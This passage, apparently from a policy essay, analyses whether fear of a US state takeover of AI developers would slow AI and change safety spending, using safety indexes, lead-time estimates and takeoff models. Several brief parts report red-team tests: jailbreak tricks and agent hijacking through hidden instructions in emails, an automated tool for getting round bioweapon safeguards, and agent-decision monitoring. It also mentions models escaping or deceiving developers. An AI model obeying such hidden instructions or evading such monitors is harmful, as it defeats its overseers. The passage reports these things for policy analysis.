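For a fear as weak as the one in 2026, a leakage rate of 10% to 40% over the next couple of years seems reasonable. The lower end is close to estimates of carbon leakage, and the upper end allows for scarce chips and easy trade in AI services. If fear cuts American development by 5% and a quarter of that moves abroad, world compute would be about 2.7% lower than without the fear. This would still reduce the overall danger, unless each dollar that moved abroad was more than four times as dangerous as each dollar cut in America.

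An actual seizure without compensation could push the rate much higher. Every investor in an American developer would then look for another country at the same time, and foreign governments would have a reason to offer them land, electricity and guarantees. Even then, getting the chips there would take years, and the US government would still decide where most of them could go.

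## Would less careful developers gain ground?

The leakage estimates treat American developers as one group, but the threat of a takeover affects some of them much more than others and hardly affects their foreign rivals. Even if no money, engineers or chips crossed a border, the threat could change who leads, because developers with little to fear would advance as fast as before. If the careful developers slow down most, AI could become more dangerous even though the world builds less of it.

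### Who has the most to fear

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most to fear from a state takeover. Both spend heavily on the assumption that investors will keep funding them, and both were on President Trump's list of companies in which the state might take a stake. The US government has also already intervened in their model releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 only after a preview for "trusted partners", which the government had requested so that it could assess the model. The government had made a similar demand of Anthropic a few weeks earlier. The risk of a takeover therefore grows as a developer's models become more capable, since a state has little reason to seize a developer whose models are a year out of date.

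Trump named xAI too, but it can draw on the other businesses of its owner, SpaceX. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work out of advertising income, so nervous investors have less influence over them. But the Sanders takeover bill would make them split off their AI operations, which would then have to raise money on their own.

The US government can't take over Chinese developers. Some of them need outside capital as badly as Anthropic does, but they have been getting it. Z.ai, which earned only $105 million in 2025, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center. The Chinese state also helps these developers. A November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) describes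 their free release of open-weight models as a deliberate national strategy, backed by state policy and capital.

The Sanders bill would not apply to small American firms that take in less than $200 million a year from AI. Open-weight projects are further protected because no government can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But neither group can reach the frontier without many chips, so the open-weight developers that could gain ground are mostly large companies.

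### Are the others less careful?

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies until early June, and seven outside experts graded it. The exposure column below is a rough judgment based on the facts above, and the other columns come from the index.

| Developer | Exposure to an American takeover | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Published safety framework |
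|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | High | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Medium | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | Medium | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | Low | D− (0.88) | No |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Low | D− (0.87) | No |
| xAI | Medium to high | F (0.65) | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | Low | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral (France) | Low | F (0.33) | No |

The worry has some basis, because the two most exposed developers have the two best scores, while the four foreign ones average 0.64. But xAI, which Trump named, failed, and two of the Chinese companies scored higher than it did. Google, which can largely fund itself, came third.

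In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A company can publish one without being careful. xAI has one, but the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and it had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions. The leaders also got poor grades on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google a D.

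The index also partly measures how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and none of the three companies that failed returned its survey. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the strongest open-weight model, is not in the index.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when testers used well-known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it never refused when they gave it, as an agent, ten exploit-writing tasks with no openly criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of the publicly known attacks that hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its emails or documents worked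 on it. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than leading American ones.

The comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai, because the testers ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers, whereas the American models had their developers' additional filters switched on. However, many people will run open-weight models this way, and anyone who does can train the model to stop refusing requests. American open-weight models have the same weakness, so part of the difference is between open and closed models rather than between China and the United States.

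Moonshot seems to have taken this problem seriously. It measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the model's parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). This is the company's own account, but few developers in any country have announced that they made a product less capable in some area.

The least exposed developers seem to be less careful on average, but care varies widely within each group, so much depends on which developers would gain. If investors abandoned Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be the most likely to benefit. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the three companies' best models were close together on Epoch AI's capability index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If the threat of a takeover weakened both Anthropic and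 OpenAI, Google would probably take the lead, which would mean a much smaller loss of care than if DeepSeek replaced Anthropic.

### How long is the lead?

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed model that the public can use. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so closed models' true lead may be longer.

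Other measures give longer leads:

| Measure | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's tests, at release in June 2026 | 6 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests, April 2026 | 8 months |

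The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the average since January comes from Epoch AI. The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks probably measure the gap better.

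The gap in dangerous skills can be wide even when the gap in general ability is narrow. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July the British and American testing institutes gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. A careless follower can therefore do less damage today than a careless leader could, although a low score does not mean that a developer is careful.

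### What a slowdown does to the lead

A lead helps safety because, as Bostrom pointed out, a careful developer can use it to pause for extra safety work. A takeover threat that slows only this developer shortens that lead without adding any of that work.

Gan's takeoff model gives a rough idea of how much those months matter for safety. In the table, the leader loses compute while its rivals lose none, and it uses what remains of a 93-day lead for safety work. Compute doubles every six months, so a developer with 11% less compute is a month behind. The last two columns show how much the safety work reduces the danger from the leader's later models.

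| Leader's loss of compute | Delay | Lead left | Danger removed, usual safety research | Danger removed, research chips moved to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.1 months | 23% | 43% |
| 11% | 1 month | 2.1 months | 16% | 32% |
| 21% | 2 months | 1.1 months | 9% | 18% |
| 29% | 3 months | 2 days | Under 1% | 1% |
| 37% | 4 months | None; a rival leads by a month | None | None |

The fear of a takeover seen in 2026 probably cut investment by less than 5%, which would shorten the leader's lead by two weeks at most. A slowdown of three or four months would erase the lead, but that would require an investment cut of about 30% or more. Where the lead is longer, as in cybersecurity, the leader would still be two or three months ahead after a four-month slowdown.

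These figures rest on Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is, and they leave out the danger from models already in use during the pause. They also depend on the leader using its lead to pause, which is doubtful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit, and some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. If a developer plans to use its lead to get further ahead, losing a few weeks of it makes little difference to safety. But if it would pause only while comfortably ahead, losing those weeks could mean it doesn't pause at all.

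### Followers that copy

If the leader slows down, followers may slow down too, rather than keep their old speed as assumed so far, because they learn a great deal from the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff and study its products. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the leader's next model comes out a month late, followers have to wait an extra month to copy from it.

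According to the House committee's report, much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, disagrees. Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months after American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation, and many people took the gap as proof that China had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was clearly better than its predecessor. Moonshot says the earlier jump to Kimi K3 came from its own innovations in model design.

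The new model is useful but inconclusive evidence that followers can improve without fresh copying. It is built on the same base as Kimi K3, and the improvement came mainly from much more training by trial and error. Moonshot could also have used material from before the defenses went up. And a follower that can improve once on its own may not be able to keep improving for a year.

The size of the gap also suggests that followers get help. Since 2022, about seven times as much new AI compute has gone to the United States as to China. If model quality depended only on compute, and compute doubled every six months, China would be about 17 months behind. On most tests, the measured lag is less than half that. Copying could explain the difference, but so could more efficient methods or Chinese developers renting chips abroad. The lag has also stayed within a fairly narrow range. In Raschka's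 data, major open-weight models have come out two to six months behind the frontier since 2024, even though the frontier has advanced enormously. This would happen if the leaders' progress helped followers advance, but also if the two groups advanced separately at the same speed.

Suppose half of a follower's progress depends on the leader. A one-month delay at the leader then eventually delays the follower by half a month, so the lead shrinks by two weeks instead of four. The follower slows down later than the leader, because it can first finish copying existing models. Copying also helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake, because it can copy only what already exists. A leader that slows down might therefore have rivals close behind it rather than ahead.

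### Does a closer race get faster?

A developer that loses some of its lead may hurry, because it has more reason to fear being overtaken. But the follower may take fewer risks, because it no longer needs them to stay in contention. Both effects occur in Gan's contest for the racing prize, and both are small.

If two developers each have a business worth $100 billion and an equal chance at a $300 billion prize, a month of delay costs each of them about $5.6 billion in expected winnings, or 2.25% of what it expects to have. If one is three months ahead, a month of delay costs the leader 2.1% and the follower 2.4%. Eliminating the lead therefore increases the leader's incentive to hurry by about 8% and reduces the follower's by about 5%. These changes are small because Gan assumes that a three-month lead raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 56%. If a short lead were worth far more,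 as it might be for a military technology, losing it could change behavior much more.

A closer race might also make an agreement to pause easier to reach. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed having the option of a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. A follower that is far behind has little reason to accept, since stopping would keep it in second place. One that is nearly level gives up less by stopping. But a follower that expects to overtake soon may prefer to wait, so a shrinking lead could delay an agreement.

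### One careful developer or all of them

Gan tests how much a single developer can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. If one of three racing developers cuts the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% to 10%, its two rivals cut theirs only to 46%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. A rule holding all three to 10% would lower it to 52%, so the lone developer achieves 30% of the reduction that the rule would. Even if one developer gives up nearly all its capability research, its rivals still use 35% of their compute for it, and the probability falls to 57%. It would fall to 6% if a rule made all three give up nearly all of theirs.

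Rivals can also speed up when one developer drops back. Each of them now has a better chance of winning the prize, which pulls in two directions. It has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it has a reason to be careful. But with one competitor out of the way, the contest among the rest is closer, and a month's head start improves its odds by more. In Gan's model, a small step back by one developer makes the others slow down if

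Π/B > N × (N − 2)

As before, Π is the racing prize, B is each survivor's business and N is the number of developers. If the ratio is smaller than the right-hand side, the others speed up. With two developers, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, it is 3, which is also the ratio Gan assumes, so if one developer cuts back slightly, the others don't change speed. With four, it is 8, and the prize would have to be very large for the others to slow down too.

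A takeover threat could lead developers to speed up when a rival slows down. If developers expected the state to take two thirds of the prize, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1. Two rivals would then respond to a small delay by a third by going slightly faster, though still much more slowly than if they expected to keep the full prize.

The developer in Gan's model slows down by choice, whereas one that loses its investors slows down because it has fewer chips. If one of the three developers had 10% less compute throughout the takeoff but learned about safety as fast as before, it would finish 18 days late. Under Gan's equations, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3% to 32.4%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 74.6%. This reduction in risk is a third of what the same cut to all three developers would bring.

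Even this small gain assumes that all three developers are equally dangerous. If the slowed developer is so careful that it contributes only a tenth of the total danger, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 0.1 percentage points. A threat that fell mainly on xAI would do more good than one that fell mainly on Anthropic, but nothing in the 2026 proposals would make it fall mainly on xAI.

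### What safety measures cost the leader

People who oppose AI safety rules in the United States often complain that the rules would let China take the lead. Supporters answer that the delay would be tiny. They estimate that the modest rules American legislators have considered so far might add about 1% in overhead, and that the next set of demands, such as outside safety audits and checks on where chips are located, might add another 1%. If that 2% came out of compute, American developers would lose about five days of a lead of at least three months.

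Critics think the second 1% is far too low. Checking the location of chips could require companies to change how they sell chips and run data centers. Some advocates also want to limit new training runs to the computing power of the previous generation, which would cost more each time developers installed more chips. Supporters usually distinguish such heavy measures from light rules. They would accept light rules in one country alone, but would accept a halt to frontier research only if other countries joined. This fits Gan's finding that a developer achieves little by stopping alone.

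Some safety measures might lengthen the lead. Better security makes models harder to steal, and limits on suspicious use make them harder to distill. If Chinese progress depends on American models as heavily as the House committee believes, a developer could gain more time by protecting its models than it loses by paying for the protection. A 5% fall in compute from fear of a takeover would set the leader back about two weeks, nearly three times as long as the supporters' 2% would, without funding any audits or security.

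## Would safety and security spending fall faster than capability spending?

A developer that loses investors has to cut spending. If it cuts capability research, safety research and security by the same percentage, each keeps its share of the budget. But people who doubt that fear of a state takeover would make AI safer expect managers to cut safety and security first.

### How large a cut in safety is too large?

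Gan's takeoff model, in which safety knowledge lowers every later hazard, gives a rough answer. In this example, a developer has 10% less compute throughout the takeoff and cuts capability research by 10%, which delays the end of the takeoff by 18 days. The rows below differ only in how the remaining compute is split between safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

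| Change in safety compute | Safety share afterwards | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Up 50% | 8.3% | 68% |
| None | 5.6% | 74% |
| Down 10% | 5.0% | 75% |
| Down 25% | 4.2% | 77% |
| Down 50% | 2.8% | 81% |
| Down 100% | 0% | 93% |

If capability research is cut by 10%, the danger stays the same when safety research is also cut by about 10%. A slightly larger cut to safety research would make the slowdown increase the danger. A developer that halved its safety compute would also have to halve its capability research to keep the danger near 75%.

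These figures are based on the assumption that half of all learning about safety needs compute. If more of it came from people thinking and observing models already in use, cutting safety compute would do less harm and firing safety staff would do more.

The timing of safety work also matters. Gan compares ways of giving safety more compute by giving customers less. A constant safety share of about 15% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Customers lose the same amount if the developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and tapers to 5% by the halfway point in capability, but the probability falls to 51%. Early safety research protects every later model, and customers lose less from it because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage. But its benefits also take the longest to arrive, so it is an obvious thing to cut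 for owners who expect to lose the company.

### Why managers might cut safety first

A 15% annual risk of takeover without compensation, as in the data center example, reduces the expected value of a return due in one year to 85% of what it would otherwise be, and of one due in five years to 44%. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on each of two projects. One improves a model's coding and brings in $13 million after a year. The other is safety research that saves the company $20 million in accidents and lawsuits after five years. At a discount rate of 10% and with no takeover risk, the coding project is worth $11.8 million today and the safety project $12.4 million, so the company should do both. With the 15% risk, the coding project is worth just over $10 million, still slightly more than it costs, but the safety project is worth only $5.5 million, so the company drops it.

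A weaker fear of takeover would reduce safety spending less. At a hazard of 2% a year, the level assumed earlier for 2026, the safety project is still worth $11.2 million. The owners would give it up only if the hazard rose above about 4%. So the threats of 2026 would have led owners to drop only safety projects that were barely worth doing.

The example overstates the company's incentive to fund safety research, because it assumes the company itself would save $20 million. Most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to other people, including rivals, so a budget committee weighs the full cost of the research against only a small part of its benefit.

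Owners may also expect the state to take over responsibility for safety along with the company. If the chance of a takeover is 15% each year, there is a 56% chance that the state will be in charge within five years. If the most dangerous models arrive around then, today's owners may assume that the government will pay to make them safe. It might not, and even if it did, new managers couldn't quickly make up for five years of missing research.

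A developer can cut safety spending without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and, as Gan notes, says in its registration statement that it assesses the pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It could therefore move chips from safety to capability research without announcing it. The company could even keep its recorded safety share constant by changing what it counts as safety. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and a manager under pressure would favor that kind.

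### Why safety spending might hold up

Capability spending can bring slow returns too, as with data centers, while some safety work brings quick ones. Better safeguards might have spared Anthropic the weeks of sales it lost when the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. Owners who worry about next year's revenue therefore have a reason to protect the safety work that keeps products available, even if they cut research on future models.

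Careful conduct might also make a takeover less likely. Suppose the owners have $100 billion at stake and expect no compensation. If $100 million of safety work a year lowers the yearly chance of a takeover by half a percentage point, it saves them an average of $500 million a year. The work would break even if it lowered the chance by a tenth of a percentage point. Its value to the owners rises with the size of the loss they fear.

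The events of 2026 give developers little reason to rely on such insurance. Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, yet the Pentagon threatened it over its limits on military use. By contrast, the government restricted the company's Fable 5 because of a weakness in its safeguards. Bostrom's point that huge profits attract takeovers suggests another limit, since safety research doesn't make a company less profitable to seize.

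Cutting safety also wouldn't save a company in trouble, because safety is too small a part of the budget. If it takes 5% of compute, a developer that has lost 10% of its chips could eliminate all safety research and still make up only half the loss. But the same arithmetic makes small cuts tempting. Moving one percentage point of compute from safety to a capability team that has half of the total would increase that team's compute by only 2% and reduce the safety team's by a fifth.

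Public commitments only partly restrain such raids. In September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), and to have internal teams, independent auditors and board committees oversee the controls. As Gan points out, the accord contains no penalties. It also doesn't require any amount of compute for safety research, so a signatory could pass its audits while cutting the research that future models will need.

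### What happens when compute costs more

Investors who fear a takeover demand higher returns, which makes every chip more expensive for the developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how a higher price of compute changes safety when developers race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

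s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of research are, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to compute. θ is the safety penalty for better performance. If θ is 2, a model that performs 1% better has safety odds about 2% lower unless the developer does more safety work.

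A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize if no disaster happens, the losers receive nothing, and a disaster harms everyone. When all developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

If developers halve both safety and capability research, the effect on safety depends on θ. With α and β both at one half and an initial 80% chance of safety, a θ of 2 raises the chance to 85%, because the weaker AI is so much easier to make safe that this outweighs the smaller safety budget. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety research matters more and the chance falls to 77%. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel. In the full model, developers also change how they divide their compute, but the threshold is still θ = 1.

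Nobody knows θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues give an example of when cheaper compute might make AI safer, a study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger. That study measured ordinary harmful answers, but making a far more capable model safe may be much harder.

The result also depends on several other assumptions. All developers choose once, at the same time, and none can enter or leave the race. Both kinds of research use only compute, so a price increase affects them equally. If safety research depends more on staff than capability research does, more expensive chips should shift spending toward safety, at least while the company can still pay its staff. Jensen and colleagues also did not prove their claims, but checked them numerically for many combinations of values.

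The model can also represent a smaller prize. Suppose developers expect the state to take half of whatever the winner earns, while they would lose as much from a disaster as before. They then make the same choices as if they kept the whole prize but compute cost twice as much and the loss from a disaster were twice as large. More expensive compute could raise or lower safety. The larger loss should make developers more careful, provided they would still bear it personally after a takeover.

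The effect of threatening only one developer with a takeover is harder to judge. Jensen and colleagues compare halving the price of compute for each of two rivals. If one considers safety far harder to achieve than the other does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more worried one is better. If their beliefs are closer, helping the less worried one is often better, because a comfortable lead reduces the pressure on it to neglect safety. When either developer can cause a disaster, helping the more worried one isn't always best, even if their beliefs differ greatly. So raising costs for the most careful developer probably does the most harm when its rivals think safety is easy to achieve.

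### What customers pay for

A developer's customers can fund safety, as well as its investors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give travelers wrong legal advice about cancellations. The mistakes damage the agencies' reputations rather than the developer's, but a safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the developer can charge more for it.

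The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each customer over the fee, and the customers decide whether to add safety training of their own. The developer invests more when the market is larger and when its bargaining position is stronger, and less when safety training costs more.

The developer may still invest too little in safety because it has to share the gains with its customers. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power and customers pay a flat subscription. If another $1 million of safety training would save the customers $1.5 million, the developer could collect only $750,000 of that through higher fees, so it would not do the training, even though everyone together would gain $500,000. The customers could solve this by agreeing to pay for the training jointly, but the separate negotiations in the model don't produce such a deal.

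Customers can also protect themselves when a developer cuts back. In Tsoy's model, customers that already do some safety training of their own make up the whole difference. Those that relied entirely on the developer start their own training only after the developer's safety level falls below what they would pay for themselves. In that case, total safety can fall, but not below that level.

This protection covers ordinary failures such as toxic answers and bad advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't do anything about a model that escapes from the developer's own data center before release. Tsoy also assumes that there is a single developer, that its customers are alike, and that access to AI doesn't let one of them drive the rest out of business.

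The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, expects companies and governments to demand more safety and security than consumers do, because they tend to be more averse to risk. Consumers often can't judge how safe a model is, and some of the harm from an unsafe model falls on other people. CNAS also warns that developers' internal use of AI can hide dangers from governments. A developer that replaces funding from nervous investors with revenue from business customers might therefore spend more on reliability but less on addressing the dangers of models that only its own staff can use.

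### What developers spend on safety

Very little public data exists on the share of AI companies' resources that goes to safety. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from July 13 to July 20. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* that AI-driven research and development took about 12%. The estimate covers one week at one company and depends on employees' best efforts to label the work.

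Safety's 6% share of research compute can also understate safety effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so a company could employ many safety researchers and still have a low compute share. But the 6% figure overstates safety's share of all compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If that was exactly 73%, and all of it was research, safety took a little over 4% of the total.

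The share of spending that goes to safety depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Its example disclosure, which doesn't describe a real company, lists 64% for capability research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that block dangerous requests. Safety's share would be 4% if it included only the other research, or 8% if it also included the classifiers.

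Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025, according to figures Gan takes from its registration statement. Without a comparable safety figure for 2025, nobody outside the company can tell whether safety spending kept pace. Spending on safety compute would have had to quadruple to keep the same share of the total. If it only doubled, its share fell by half even as total spending boomed.

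OpenAI's experience suggests that a growing budget doesn't protect safety work. In 2023 the company pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company grew. If the company's compute doubled every year, the share would fall from 20% to 2.5% in three years. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team meant to use the compute, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get it.

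Commercial success can reduce the share of compute that goes to research, including safety research. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, as it served more customers. If safety kept the same share of research, its share of all compute would have fallen by about a third. A developer that lost its investors and needed more revenue would have a strong reason to shift even more compute from research to serving customers.

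Some safety costs grow with use, so a company can't easily hold them fixed. IT之家 reported that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that AI agents made on its systems in August 2026, and that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A manager could save money by cutting that number to 25, and customers would see no difference in the company's models.

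Automation may make some safety work cheaper. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that the company updates, describes an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. On eight test questions and three generations of safeguards, the system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations. It took one or two days, while the contests for human attackers had taken weeks or months. A smaller budget could buy more testing than before. But automated testing relies more on compute than human testing does, so a chip shortage would hurt it more.

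Safety gets a small share even when money is plentiful, but these figures all come from a period of rapid growth, so they don't show what managers do when money runs short.

### Injuries, airlines and nuclear plants

In older industries, companies short of cash seem to have cut safety even though injuries hurt their owners as well. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared injury rates at American workplaces across companies with different amounts of debt. It also looked at sudden gains and losses of cash, which help separate the effect of money from the effect of bad management. Injuries rose with debt and after companies lost cash, and fell after companies gained it. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth substantially less.

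Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly the smaller airlines. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, since a badly run airline may both lose money and maintain its aircraft poorly. But it suggests that the fear of losing passengers after a crash was not enough to make safety independent of profit.

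Evidence from nuclear power suggests the opposite. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some officials worried that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at the others. She found that safety did not get worse at the sold plants, and by some measures it improved.

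A likely reason is that an independent power company earns nothing from a reactor that is shut down. The equipment failures that threaten safety also threaten revenue, so maintenance pays for itself. Frontier developers have a similar incentive to prevent safeguard failures that would take a model off the market, as happened with Fable 5. That incentive doesn't extend to studying how a future model might deceive its developers, because skipping that research doesn't interrupt today's sales.

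The nuclear plants moved from tightly regulated owners to more commercial ones, roughly the opposite of a state takeover, and their safety did not decline. That is a reason to doubt that more state control would automatically make an AI developer safer. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected the plants before and after the sales, and no agency has comparable power over AI research.

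None of the three studies covers companies that feared expropriation. The workplace and airline studies are about shortages of money, but a takeover threat can affect safety in other ways too. A company with plenty of cash might still cut long-term safety work because it expects to lose the results. All three studies also concern dangers that engineers understood well, in industries with inspectors and decades of accident records. Safety research on frontier AI is closer to developing new protections than to maintaining existing ones, and companies can postpone development more easily than maintenance.

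A small drop in investment would probably leave everyday safeguards intact, because customers and governments notice when they fail. Visibility doesn't guarantee protection, though, since companies short of cash let workplace injuries rise even though injuries are visible. Long-term safety research is more vulnerable to cuts.

### Security and stolen models

A frontier model is very expensive to train, but the finished product is a set of files. A thief who copies them gets the capability without paying for the research and avoids the developer's monitoring and classifiers, which stay on the developer's servers. He still needs chips, which limits what he can do with the model.

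Suppose a careless rival is six months behind and would catch up by stealing the leader's model. If weaker security raised the chance of a theft during the takeoff by ten percentage points, the rival would gain 0.6 months on average, or about 18 days. A 10% cut in the leader's compute would delay the leader by the same amount. A modest saving on security could therefore help the rival catch up by as much as the loss of funding slowed the leader.

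The AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown reduces what each thief can steal. This benefit is largest if the leader cuts capability research but keeps its security spending, because cutting security too would let more thefts succeed.

Owners have a better reason to pay for security than for most safety research, since they own what would be stolen. A frontier model loses value quickly, so spending to protect it also pays back quickly. But owners don't bear the harm a thief does to others with the model, so their own losses understate the value of protecting it. Some of the strongest protections, such as data centers with no connection to the outside world, also take years to build and slow everyone's work in the meantime.

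Fear of a takeover could raise or lower security spending. A government that considers a model vital for defense might seize the developer to keep foreign spies out, so the developer could spend more on security to remove that reason for a takeover. But a developer that expects the government to bring its own guards and secure buildings may delay paying for them itself. It may also hesitate to make its systems suitable for handling military secrets if that would make them easier for the state to take over.

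Security depends on more than money. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from May 15 to September 30 so that it could use the same resources for more general improvements. It raised $65 billion that month, so the shortage was presumably of skilled people and attention. By October it had built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, but had not focused on matching physical protection. A developer with less money would face harder trade-offs like this, and would find it harder to keep the few people who can do the work.

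Anthropic's security schedule is already tight. The company thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research, as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete most of the general security improvements by July 1, 2027, and says it can't promise any specific level of protection against future attackers. If a budget cut delayed those improvements by six months, Anthropic might automate much of its own research for most of a year before it finished securing the results.

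## Is the threat of takeover a good way to slow AI?

If a slower pace would make AI safer, a government could slow it by means other than the threat of a takeover. It could limit the compute used for research, forbid stronger models until developers show that those models are safe, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or help them share the gains. Four tests are useful for comparing these measures: whether they bind all developers, so that careful ones don't lose ground; whether they spare safety work; whether they take effect when the risk is highest; and whether a government can adjust them, or lift them when the danger has passed.

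### How the threat does on the four tests

The threat of a takeover mainly slows American developers that need outside money, and does not affect Chinese ones. It makes owners doubt any spending that takes years to pay back, including much safety research. Most of the delay also comes too early. In Gan's takeoff model, a 10% cut in compute adds 18 days, but only two of them fall in the second half of the capability range, where most of the danger is.

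Nobody can set the strength of the threat, because it depends on elections and on what politicians say. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The election gave investors somewhat more reason to worry about the Sanders bill, which looked unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress, but it did not make any model more dangerous. The threat would also be hard to lift, because the next president or Congress can break a president's promise not to seize a developer.

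The threat's one advantage is that it needs no new agency, treaty or way of measuring what a model can do, and it already existed in 2026, when none of the alternatives below was federal law. Senator Sanders comes close to defending it as a way to slow AI when he says that Americans must be able to do so. But he wants the public to control the companies, which is different from wanting investors to fear losing them.

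### The pacing proposals of 2026

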